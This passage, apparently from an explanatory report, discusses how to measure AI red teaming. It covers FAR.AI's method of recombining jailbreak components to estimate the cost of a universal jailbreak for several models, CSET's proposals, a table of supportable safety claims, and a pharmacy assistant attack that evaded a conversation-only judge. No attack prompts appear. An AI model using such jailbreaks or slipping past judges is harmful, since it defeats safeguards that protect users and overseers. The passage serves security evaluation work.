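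A list of discovered faults is hard to interpret, which is the weakness of this view. If a developer reports finding and fixing 12 faults, the model may have had 13 or 1,000. A poor red team will find few faults, which could make a careless developer look safe. The pharmacy also has to choose between models, and lists from different red teams will not help it much.

FAR.AI, an AI research non-profit in California, has tried to turn red teaming into a measurement. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes how its researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts and built software that recombined them. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under the same conditions. For each model, they estimated how much an attacker with the same software would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more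 than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area.

Breaking Grok 4.5 cost the researchers $58 across all the subjects they tested, and $24 for computer attacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their method would cost more than $14,000. They described this figure as a lower limit, "not a certificate of safety".

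Cost is a sensible unit if, as Hebbard and colleagues argued, security means making a break-in cost more than it is worth. Using the same attacks under the same conditions also avoids the mismatched counting that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised. But the figures are for an attacker who makes little effort. According to FAR.AI, an expert who learned from each result could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks in some models. The cost also applies only to the first attacker, because anyone who finds a universal jailbreak can post it online for others to use. With a $14,000 limit, the figures also cannot show which of the two strongest models is harder to break.

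CSET suggested other ways to make red teaming more measurable. One is to attack the model both with and without its safeguards. This is a good idea because it would show how much the safeguards contribute. A model may fail to give dangerous advice only because it doesn't know any. CSET also proposed counting how many characters or words an attacker has to change to defeat a new version of a model. That seems less promising, because the size of the change may not show whether the attacker needed a new idea or reused an old trick.

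The supplier of the pharmacy's assistant could make different claims depending on which kind of evidence it had.

| Evidence | What the supplier could claim | What it could not claim |
|---|---|---|
| A search for unknown faults that found some | This version had these faults, and we have fixed the ones on this list | We found most of the faults |
| A search for unknown faults that found none | People with these skills, this access and this much time found nothing serious | The assistant is safe |
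| One measured success rate | With these goals, attackers, number of attempts and judge, 2% of attacks succeeded | Criminals will succeed 2% of the time |
| Two comparable success rates | Under the same conditions, and after correcting for the judge's errors, the new version resisted these attacks better than the old one | The new version will resist other attacks better |

A supplier can make the claims in the last two rows only if somebody has already discovered what to measure. A judge that read only the pharmacy assistant's conversations would have given the double-dose attack a success rate of 0%. The team could measure the attack properly only after someone looked at the order log.
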